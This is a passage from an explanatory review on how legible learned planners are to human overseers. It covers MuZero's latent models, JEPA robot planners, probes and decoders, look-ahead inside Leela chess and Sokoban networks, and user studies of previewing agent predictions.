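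A larger set of policies therefore forces the model to get more things right, though not everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model can predict anything about features that don't affect the value of any policy in $\Pi$. If no policy reacts to the colour of the pallets, the model may predict that they are all blue. They also prove that if a model is value equivalent for every possible policy, the best policy according to the model is also the best in reality. Ignoring colour helps the agent's designer because it leaves more of the model's capacity for things that matter. But it makes oversight harder, because an overseer can see that a prediction is false without knowing whether the decision depends on it.

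### How MuZero learns its model

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, matches its predecessor's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and also plays Atari games. AlphaZero searches with the real rules, so every position in its tree could occur on a board. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules, made up of three networks. The first turns the current position into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and a move, and predicts the next latent state and the reward. The third takes a latent state and outputs its value and a policy prior, which gives a probability for each move. MuZero runs MCTS entirely on latent states.

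To train the networks, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game that starts at time $t$ and feeds the moves from that game into the model for $K$ steps. It then adds up three kinds of error:

$$L = \sum_{k} \Big[ \ell^{r}(u^k, r_{t+k}) + \ell^{v}(v^k, V_{t+k}) + \ell^{p}(p^k, q_{t+k}) \Big]$$

Each $\ell$ measures the mismatch between a prediction and its target, and the sum runs over the $K$ steps. The first term compares the predicted reward $u^k$ with the reward $r_{t+k}$ in the recorded game. The second compares the predicted value $v^k$ with $V_{t+k}$, which combines the rewards of the next few steps with a search's estimate of later rewards. The third compares the predicted move probabilities $p^k$ with $q_{t+k}$, the share of the search's visits that went to each move.

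MuZero's training loss depends on a latent state only through the reward, value and move probabilities that the networks compute from it. No term compares the latent state with the board. Suppose someone shuffled the entries of every latent vector in a trained MuZero in the same way, and adjusted the networks to undo the shuffle before using the vectors. The outputs and the loss would stay the same, but a person who had learned to read the old vectors could not read the new ones. The same is true of any other reversible scrambling. The networks can also discard information. If two positions have the same rewards, values and move probabilities whatever moves follow, one latent state can represent both.

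MuZero may still represent the board, because keeping track of the pieces is an obvious way to predict who will win. But training encourages this only as far as it improves the three predictions.

Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a measure of how far the model is from value equivalence. Training therefore pushes the model towards predicting the right values, at least for the policies that produced the recorded games. The theory doesn't determine how close the model gets.

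### Moves that MuZero would not play

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They had the real rules of all three, so they could compare the rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions would really earn.

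When the agents followed their own policies, the model's predictions were almost perfect for a step or two and then got steadily worse, even within the number of steps used in training (10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data.

He et al. then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its value. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate at predicting the value of the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning because a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model gives it a poor value.

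The last experiment tested the search itself. He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts in the model, so that the results would depend more on the model. They then ran the search with and without the policy prior:

| | Search without the prior | Search with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, but much worse than with the real rules | Beats the prior alone |
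| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the prior alone |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Does not beat the prior alone |

The prior makes such a difference because of how MuZero chooses which action to simulate next. It picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_a + c\, p_a\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the action's estimated value so far, $p_a$ its prior probability, $n_a$ its visit count, $N$ the total visit count, and $c$ a factor of about 1.25. After 100 simulations, an untried action with a prior of 0.5 gets a bonus of 1.25 × 0.5 × 10 = 6.25, while one with a prior of 0.001 gets 0.0125. If values lie between 0 and 1, the search will almost never try the second action.

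The prior mainly saves time in AlphaZero, but in MuZero it also keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model can predict. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole and found that the model's errors were smaller on the futures the search explored with the prior than on those it explored without it.

This makes it harder to find out why MuZero rejected a move. An explainer could run more simulations of a neglected option with the planners in the previous section, but with MuZero those simulations would use the model where it is least reliable. The new figures would look like the others in the tree but might be much less accurate.

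He et al. go further and speculate that MuZero's model helps mostly by giving the program a more powerful way to compute values and policies, rather than by letting it discover new plans. If so, MuZero's search tree is partly extra computation, and it would be a mistake to read its branches as futures the program foresaw.

The evidence on how much search adds to the policy prior is mixed. He and colleagues found that agents that searched did much better than agents that followed the prior alone, though they note that the value network may deserve some of the credit. They cite a 2021 study by Hamrick and colleagues, which found that searching at test time added little in most domains. When the prior alone would have chosen the same action, the search tree is a weak explanation of the choice. He and colleagues tested only three fairly simple games with no randomness. They warn against extending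 their results to related methods with extra training losses, which might force the latent states to follow the real game more closely.

### Planning by distance to a goal

MuZero attaches a value to each latent state, but another family of planners computes only a distance between latent states. The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta built on LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Researchers hid parts of clips from over a million hours of internet video and trained the model to predict latent states for the missing parts instead of their pixels. A version for robots, V-JEPA 2-AC, also takes the robot's actions as input.

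These models are deliberately built without a decoder to turn latent states back into pictures. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) attributes the difficulty of interpreting the models to this design choice.

Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, set out how such planners work. A person supplies a photo of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. The encoder $E$ turns the current camera image $o_0$ and the goal image $o_g$ into latent states, and the predictor $P$ works out where each sequence of actions would lead. The planner then solves

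$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \lVert \hat z_H - E(o_g) \rVert \quad \text{where} \quad \hat z_0 = E(o_0), \quad \hat z_{k+1} = P(\hat z_k, a_k)$$

The planner usually samples many action sequences, keeps those that end closest to the goal, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that this takes V-JEPA 2-AC about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a similar planner that generates images.

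An overseer can look at the current image and the goal image, but everything the planner calculates between them is a vector or a distance. If one plan's distance to the goal is 0.31 and another's is 0.35, the planner chooses the first. These distances have no unit, and nobody chose what they measure.

Suppose the goal photo shows the cup on the shelf and the arm beside it. One plan gets the arm into the right pose but leaves the cup on the table. The other puts the cup on the shelf but leaves the arm somewhere else. If the encoder uses more of the latent state for the arm than for the cup, the first plan may end closer to the goal in latent space. Anyone who saw both predicted scenes would choose the second plan, but the planner displays only the two distances.

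In extreme cases, the cup may not be in the latent state at all. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) studies scenes in which most of the image stays still. An encoder can meet the training objective while discarding both the robot's pusher and the objects it is supposed to push, because a static background is easy to predict. The prediction error can therefore be low even though the model has lost the information the task depends on. The paper fixes this by adding a loss that trains the encoder to produce latent states from which the robot's action can be inferred.

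The distance can also be too coarse. Terver and colleagues found that robot arms relying only on a camera got near the goal and then oscillated, because small movements hardly changed the latent state. Adding measurements of the arm's own position helped.

### Accurate predictions and bad plans

These planners work only over short distances. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested how short, using V-JEPA 2, its successor V-JEPA 2.1 and three other visual encoders on simulated robot tasks. At various points in an expert's demonstration, the model predicted the results of the expert's next five steps and of 100 random alternatives, then ranked them by how close they came to a later frame of the demonstration. A model counted as reliable if it ranked the expert's actions above at least 90% of the alternatives.

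With five-step predictions, the models were reliable only for targets 5 to 10 steps away, but experts took 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend this range. On recordings of real robots, the range was between zero and five steps, although the two results aren't directly comparable.

Prediction errors turned out to explain little of the drop in success as targets get farther away. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, and measured the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. Success still fell from 92% with targets five steps away to 41% with targets twenty steps away. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%.

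A short rollout can't reach a distant goal, so the planner picks the actions that end closest to it. The main problem with this scoring is that a gripper may have to move away from the goal first, for instance to get into position to grasp something. The planner scores such a detour poorly unless the plan is long enough to include the grasp.

An overseer who checked the perfect simulator's predictions one by one would have found no errors, yet more than half the attempts failed. Named variables would help a little, since a person could see that the predicted hand position ends up far from the target. With latent states, the person would see only that the plan's distance from the target was the smallest of several large ones.

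The experiments with V-JEPA 2.1 also suggest a more legible way to plan:

| How the robot planned | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Five steps ahead, without checking real outcomes | 23% |
| Five steps ahead, replanning after every step | 30% |
| Thirty steps ahead, with the same amount of computation | 47% |
| Thirty steps ahead, replanning, with six times the computation | 52% |
| Five steps ahead, replanning, with a new goal image every few steps | 76% |

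The intermediate goal images in the last row helped most, and a person can understand them. An overseer could look through pictures of a hand at a drawer, the hand on the handle and the open drawer, and object to any of them. But the images came from an expert's recording of the same task, and Alrasheed and colleagues say that obtaining them any other way is still an open problem. Even with good images, the overseer could not tell how the robot planned to get from one to the next.

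The same study gives strong evidence that the predictions drive the robot's choices. In an earlier comparison, a planner with an untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8% of attempts, although it had the same kind of intermediate goals. In another test, a policy that maps images and instructions straight to actions proposed eight options, and the world model chose between them. Success rose from 65% to 77%, while using an untrained predictor was worse than using no world model. So a planner that uses latent states can choose by comparing predicted outcomes, but people lack a way to read those outcomes.

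### Turning latent states back into pictures

One remedy is to train a decoder, a separate network that turns latent states into images. Researchers train it on latent states from real camera images and then apply it to the latent states that the model predicts.

Terver and colleagues used decoders in this way to compare three models of a robot arm next to a cup. They gave each model two sequences of actions that differed only in whether the gripper closed or opened before moving up. A good model should predict that the cup rises only if the gripper closes. Anyone can judge the decoded pictures, and the researchers' own model handled the difference better than V-JEPA 2-AC. This is a qualitative comparison on one example, but it tests something an overseer would want to know. The researchers also warn that models that can faithfully predict the results of many actions may still fail at planning.

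A decoded picture can mislead people because some of it comes from the decoder. Suppose the warehouse robot's latent states contain no information about pallets. A decoder trained on photos of an aisle that is clear 90% of the time may well draw a clear aisle. The manager would conclude that the robot predicts no blockage, when its model makes no prediction about pallets. A picture can also mislead when the decoder recovers a pallet perfectly from a few entries that have almost no effect on the planner's distances. The manager would assume that the planner had taken the pallet into account.

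A decoder therefore shows what a network can recover from a latent state, which may be more or less than what the planner uses.

### Reading variables with probes

Probes have the same limitation. A probe is a small network that researchers train to read one named variable, such as the angle of a pole, from a finished model's latent states. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) applies probes to three planners and learning agents, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, in simple physical simulations such as Cart Pole.

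The probes mostly read positions well, with errors 0–7% as large as those of a probe trained on shuffled data. Velocity errors were 3–22% on the same scale, and were much larger when the models learned from images than when they received the physical state directly. That makes sense, because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

These results concern latent states that the encoder computes from real observations, but a planner chooses actions using latent states that the model predicts. To show the difference, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built an artificial planner whose latent state was the true physical state, then added noise to its predictions. The probes still recovered every variable perfectly, while the planner's performance collapsed.

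They therefore also measured how well predicted latent states match the ones that the encoder computes once the real outcome is known. A score of 100% means a perfect match. Two of the Cart Pole results, both for models that learned from images, are particularly striking:

- TD-MPC2 scored only 29.6% ten steps ahead, but still performed the task well.
- LeWM scored 96.7% ten steps ahead, but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the physical state directly.

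TD-MPC2 trains a policy and a value function along with its model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that these may also contain predictive information and make up for the model's errors. If so, decoding the model's predictions would poorly explain what the agent did. LeWM has no policy or value function, and its failure shows that accurate predictions over ten steps may not be enough for a task that takes much longer.

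TD-MPC2's low score may be partly due to the test, which used data from random actions to cover a wide range of situations. MuZero's model does worst on actions its agent wouldn't take, as He and colleagues had already found, so TD-MPC2's predictions might be better for its own actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that good performance implies an accurate model, and do not claim that every latent model fails in this way.

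Probes are more useful when researchers apply them to predicted states and compare the readings with what happens next. In Cart Pole, the decoded predictions of all three image-based models drifted from the real motion in less than a second, which anyone could see on a graph of the pole's angle. But an overseer who has to approve an action beforehand can't yet make this comparison.

A probe can also recover the robot's action from a predictor's output when the predictor gets the consequences wrong, because the predictor receives the action as an input and can leave a trace of it in the output. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by training one probe to recover the action from real changes in the latent state and another to recover it from predicted changes, then trying each probe on the other kind of change.

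In a simple navigation task, a model received extra training to make actions recoverable from its predictions. The error of a probe that recovered actions from predicted changes fell from 80 to 8 on the paper's scale, but its error on real changes hardly moved, from 80.3 to 79.4. Across several such models, probes that worked well on predicted changes did much worse on real ones. The models had learned to encode actions in their predictions in a way that didn't match how those actions changed the real environment. A display built on such a probe might correctly report "the robot moves left" for every predicted step just by reading back the command.

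Chen and colleagues also tested which measurements correlate with planning success. In a cube-moving task, a model's prediction error correlated fairly weakly with its success (rank correlation 0.50). How well a probe could recover actions from real changes correlated much more strongly (0.81). Training that improved this second measure raised success from 74% to 84%, while training that made actions recoverable from predictions raised it only to 78%. So some of what a probe can recover matters for planning, but researchers have to find out which parts. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* also reports that applying its repair to larger encoders restored the probe results but not planning performance.

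Engineers could have the planner choose actions using the same decoded variables that the overseer sees. If it scored each predicted state by the decoded height of the cup, the overseer would see the number that determined the action and could compare it with the heights of the table and the shelf. But the decoder's errors would then affect the choice of plan, and a search through thousands of plans would tend to favour those whose scores those errors inflate.

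## Do neural networks without explicit search also plan?

Researchers have found future moves represented inside networks that have no separate world model and run no search. Such a network counts as a reactive policy, but some of the many calculations it does between observation and action may amount to looking ahead. If so, the main difference between planners and reactive policies may be how much of their computation overseers can see, rather than the computation itself.

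### Two tools for looking inside

Researchers use probes to read variables from a planner's latent states, and can also use them to test whether a network represents a move that the agent hasn't made yet. A probe might succeed by computing the move itself instead of reading it from the network. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw observation, and compare the two probes' accuracy.

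Activation patching can show whether a network uses the information that a probe detects, which the probe alone can't show. Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Researchers run the network on two chess positions that are almost identical, differing by one pawn, for example. They then run it on the first position again, but replace the activations at one place in the network with those from the second. If the output changes a lot, the network was relying on the information at that place. Ablation is a cruder test that sets the activations to zero instead.

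Chess researchers often measure these effects in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct move. If $p$ starts at 50%, a drop of 1.5 in the log odds lowers it to 18%.

### Leela's next move but one

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a network with MCTS. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only its policy network, without the search. This network turns a position into a probability for each legal move. It plays at a Lichess rating of over 2600 using a single pass through its 15 layers per move.

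The network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what it stores about each one. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate, which is the third move counting both sides. If the network looks ahead, the vector for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

Jenner and colleagues present three lines of evidence that the network looks ahead. First, they patched the network's activations one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the square they had altered, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

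Attention heads move information between squares in the network. One head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, using just one of the network's about 1.5 million attention weights. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, and the network seems to use them to work out what the piece could do after the third move.

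A probe was 92% accurate at identifying the square where the third move would land, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network.

The 92% applies only to selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that the full network got wrong, and kept about 22,500, each with a single best line. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, where simple rules of thumb may be enough. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before filtering. The results are weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

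Planning also requires comparing alternative lines of play, so following one line is not enough. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for signs of this comparison in 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, so it seems to consider both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe was much less accurate for the seventh.

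The mechanism varies a lot with the type of position. The attention head that matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square matters much less in other puzzles. Probing and patching also give different results for the opponent's replies. Probes can partly read the replies, but patching shows no clear direct effect from them. Cruz points out that patching can miss information spread over many components, while probes can find information that the network doesn't use to choose its move. So an overseer can't yet use these tools to determine whether the network took the opponent's reply into account.

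### Solutions that Leela finds and drops

Even a network that looks ahead correctly may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer, but a later layer replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

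They then repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the unsolved puzzles. As before, the third move's square mattered, the same attention head carried information back from it, and a probe could read the third move, with up to 79% accuracy compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The look-ahead apparently worked but did not determine the move.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the correct line involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. When they adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 and spoiled 129, so the preference for safety sometimes leads to the correct move.

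An overseer who found the look-ahead and assumed it explained the move would be wrong in these positions. They would also need to know about the later layers to explain the move faithfully.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trace an entire decision in a newer Leela network. They break its activations down into thousands of simpler features, many with a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". In one position White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and gives a pawn capture a higher one. Suppressing the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raises the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%. The pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the network was giving too much weight to defence.

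Few people would have guessed that from the board. The method is also still imprecise. Some features have no clear meaning, and the descriptions of some tactical features fit only about 70% of the cases where the feature is active.

### Routes inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A type of network called DRC learns the game by trial and error, without a separate world model. Its memory is laid out as a grid that matches the board, and the network usually updates it three times before each action.

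Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". The probes predicted these far more accurately from the network's memory than from the raw board. When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets.

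The network extends these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it can extend several at once. In some examples it starts with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then switches to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the routes became more accurate as the network kept updating its memory.

They also edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, then changed the agent's memory so that squares on the short route were marked "never" and the start of the long route pointed the right way. With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. With random edits of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. This is strong evidence that the planned routes affect what the agent does. The evidence that the agent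 evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network contains a plan, which predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. An observer could easily mistake this for confusion.

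In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them hold parts of routes. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box there to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

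The network's weights extend each route one square at a time. Negative numbers at obstacles can spread back along a route and erase it, which is a form of backtracking. If two routes for the same box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network picks whichever route connects to the target first, without recording either route's length. The shorter route usually connects sooner, so someone watching the agent would naturally say that it compared the lengths. The researchers used their finding to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Saying that the agent chooses the shorter route therefore usually predicts its choice correctly, but doesn't faithfully explain how it chose.

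Probes can mislead by picking up channels that merely correlate with the plan, as earlier probes did. When researchers used a probe for the agent's own movement to try to change its next action, they succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% when they used the channels that carry the plan. For box movements, the gap was small, at 82.5% with the probe and 86.3% with the channels.

### A world model inside every capable agent?

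These studies show that particular networks look ahead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more general result, though about world models rather than plans. If an agent is good enough at a wide range of long tasks, its policy must contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and watch its first action. Suppose a warehouse robot accepts any goal, and the short aisle is blocked on 10% of trips. An engineer asks it either to turn on a green light and then meet at most $k$ blockages in 100 trips through that aisle, or to turn on a red light and then meet more than $k$. A capable robot picks the more likely result, so it chooses red for every $k$ up to 9 and green from 10 upwards. From this switch, the engineer can infer that the aisle is blocked about 10% of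 the time, without having the robot make the trips or looking inside it.

In general, let $P$ be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a certain next state, and $\hat P$ the estimate. Let $n$ be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and $\delta$ its maximum failure rate. This means that it achieves every such goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. Then

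$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The 100 trips count as 201 sub-goals, two for each trip and one for the light. For a perfect robot with $P = 0.1$, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.18/200} = 0.03$. With $\delta = 0.5$, the maximum rises only to about 0.04.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe it fully, that the environment's rules stay the same, and that every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent accepts many goals and doesn't choose at random. Leela and the Sokoban agent each have only one goal, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from the policy of an agent that is only good at achieving immediate results.

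In a simulated environment with 20 states, the method worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The average error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. An agent that looked up the best action for every goal and situation in an enormous table would also satisfy the theorem, without predicting anything when it chose an action.

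The result is also of limited use for finding mistakes, because it recovers the true probabilities by assuming that the agent is competent. A floor manager wants to know where the robot is wrong, for example if it treats the risk of a blockage as 10% when it is really 50%. Richens and colleagues offer a version that could help. If the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, right or wrong, the same method recovers that model. But an overseer would need some reason to believe that the agent is this consistent.

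*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Under this version, even an agent to which every state looks the same must choose as if it knew the hidden probabilities. After its first choice, however, it can wander at random and reach the goal without detecting that it has. The claim that an agent contains a world model is therefore much weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick.

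### Reading a plan and recovering one

An agent that displays no plan may still have one. A reactive policy may represent moves many steps ahead, and an overseer who sees only its next action can't object to the later moves. Researchers can sometimes recover this hidden plan, but doing so takes far more work than reading an explicit search, and the result is less certain.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared Sokoban agents that use explicit search with agents that don't. They trained networks to predict an agent's next five actions, with and without access to its internal calculations. For MuZero, access to the sequence of moves its search simulated most often raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. For a DRC agent and a simpler reactive network, access to the hidden activations improved predictions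 only moderately.

This supports the usual claim about planners, with two caveats. The predictors were neural networks, so the study doesn't show what a person could have read. Chung and colleagues also gave MuZero a world model that predicts the board itself, whereas the original MuZero predicts only latent states.

They also found that they could predict the reactive agents better by running them in a learned simulator. With an accurate simulator, this worked better than even predicting the planners from their own plans. With a poor one, its accuracy generally fell more than that of predictions based on plans. Someone who only wants to know what an agent will do next may therefore not need to read its plan, though a simulation doesn't show why the agent acts as it does.

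The reasons for a decision take much more work to recover. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel of a small network by hand and still could not label 21 of the 96. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks of the same design, so some of this work carries over, but someone studying a different agent may have to start again. Researchers also need something to check their interpretations against. For Leela they had puzzles with known solutions, and for Sokoban they could see where the boxes ended up. An overseer who has to approve an unfamiliar decision in advance has no known solution or outcome to check against.

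A program with an explicit search can record every line it simulated and every number it used to choose, so nobody has to train a probe to find them or run an experiment to show that the final choice depended on them. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value network rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move its policy chose. Comparing the two ratings would expose most of these mistakes, although it might also wrongly flag good moves.

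But an explicit search doesn't remove the need to look inside networks. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the full Leela engine on the forgotten puzzles, it found the correct moves if it had enough time to search. It took longer than it would have if the policy network had stopped one layer earlier, because the last layer lowered the correct move's rating, so the search gave that move fewer simulations. Someone reading the tree of a short search would see a sacrifice with very few visits. They could tell that the policy network had rated it poorly, but not that the network had found the winning continuation before its last layer lowered the rating.

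## Do people understand an agent better when shown what it expects?

In most experiments, people who see what an agent expects, or where its options would lead, predict its actions and diagnose its failures better than people who only watch it. But most of the agents in these experiments did not plan when they acted. Researchers produced the predictions with simulators or extra networks, so the results are better evidence about the effect of showing people predictions than about the effect of an agent's planning.

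### Coffee in a rearranged kitchen

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional game. They invented odd recipes, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense. Then they changed one thing in each agent's surroundings, which made the agent fail or waste time, and asked participants what had gone wrong.

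The agents used DreamerV3, a learning method with a latent world model. During training, the model generates imagined sequences of events, and the agent improves its policy on them. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this "background planning" and contrasts it with DreamerV3's ancestor PlaNet, which used model predictive control. After training, the agent still needs the world model, but only to encode its observations, as *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The policy then picks each action directly, without a search, so the agent has no comparison of outcomes to show.

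The world model could predict what would have followed from the action a user wanted, but Singh and colleagues argue that users mostly know this already and want to know why the agent did something else. They therefore trained a second model on the same recordings in reverse order. Given an action and the state it should lead to, this reverse model generates an image of the state before the action. If the user expected the agent to milk a cow, for example, the image might show the cow where the agent usually found it. Participants saw the situation in which the agent would have taken the action they expected, rather than a future it had predicted.

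The experiment had 70 participants, recruited online and randomly assigned to two groups. Everyone watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. One group, with 37 people, also saw an image from the reverse model alongside each snapshot. Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases for what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

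| Change to the agent's surroundings | Correct with the images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The group with the images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and a lower workload. Both groups took about three and a half minutes per scenario.

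These differences are large and hold in all four scenarios. The experiment covered one of the three tests of legibility, whether people can say why an agent acted as it did, and specifically why it failed. It didn't measure whether they could predict the agent's behaviour in another kitchen. Participants also didn't have to detect a bad decision, because they knew from the start that something had gone wrong.

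The set-up also made the images unusually informative. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents, training each in a single unchanging environment so that one small change would make it fail. A reverse model trained on the same data could generate little except images of that environment, so participants could solve much of the task by comparing pictures of it before and after the change. An ordinary screenshot of the original kitchen might have helped just as much, but no group saw one. An agent trained in hundreds of kitchens would have less definite expectations, and images of them might be harder to use.

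The agent also never uses the reverse model, so an image is only an estimate of when the policy would have acted differently. Researchers can check this estimate by building the pictured kitchen and running the agent in it. Singh and colleagues hope that users will similarly rearrange the world, instead of retraining the agent, to get the behaviour they want, but they did not test this.

### Previewing a robot arm's motion

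A robot arm that computes its path before moving has a prediction to show, namely the path. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, asked 32 people to judge whether an arm would hit blocks on a table. Everyone judged the same 14 motions in three ways:

- With no preview, they watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.
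- With a monitor, they saw a 3D model of the arm in its planned positions, along with a depth camera's view of the blocks. They could turn the scene with a mouse and keyboard.
- With a headset, they saw the planned positions overlaid on the real table and could walk around it.

Accuracy alone can mislead here, because someone who calls every motion a collision never misses one. Rosen and colleagues therefore also calculated a measure called $d'$:

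$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of collisions a person flags, and $F$ is the share of safe motions they flag. The function $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means the person can't tell collisions from safe motions at all.

| | No preview | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| $d'$ | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Seconds per judgement | Not comparable | 19.4 | 12.0 |

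For someone who makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the headset's score would mean flagging about 81% of collisions and 19% of safe motions. The monitor's would mean about 68% and 32%. The headset also cut the time per judgement by 38%. (The paper gives 62%, which is how much longer people took with the monitor.)

This experiment used the hardest test, finding an error, and people had to do it before the arm moved. The headset preview helped them. The monitor displayed the same planned motion, but people did not do significantly better with it than with no preview, even though they had already practiced on the same 14 motions in the round without a preview, which always came first. As in the refineries, showing a plan on a screen was not enough to make it useful. Many participants found the mouse controls cumbersome or confusing.

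The headset may have had a second advantage. People wearing it compared the plan with the actual blocks, while people at the monitor compared it with the camera's version of them. If the camera had missed a block, anyone relying on the monitor would have missed it too.

Engineers are still developing such previews. *ROS2MR* (2026), for example, connects motion-planning software to a mixed-reality display. But success with motion may not carry over to task plans, such as the order in which a robot does its chores. Everyone agrees that an arm shouldn't hit the blocks, but *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of research on interpretable behaviour, points out that people can have vastly different expectations about task plans. An overseer may object to such a plan because they prefer a different one, rather than because it contains an error.

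### Explaining an action by its consequences

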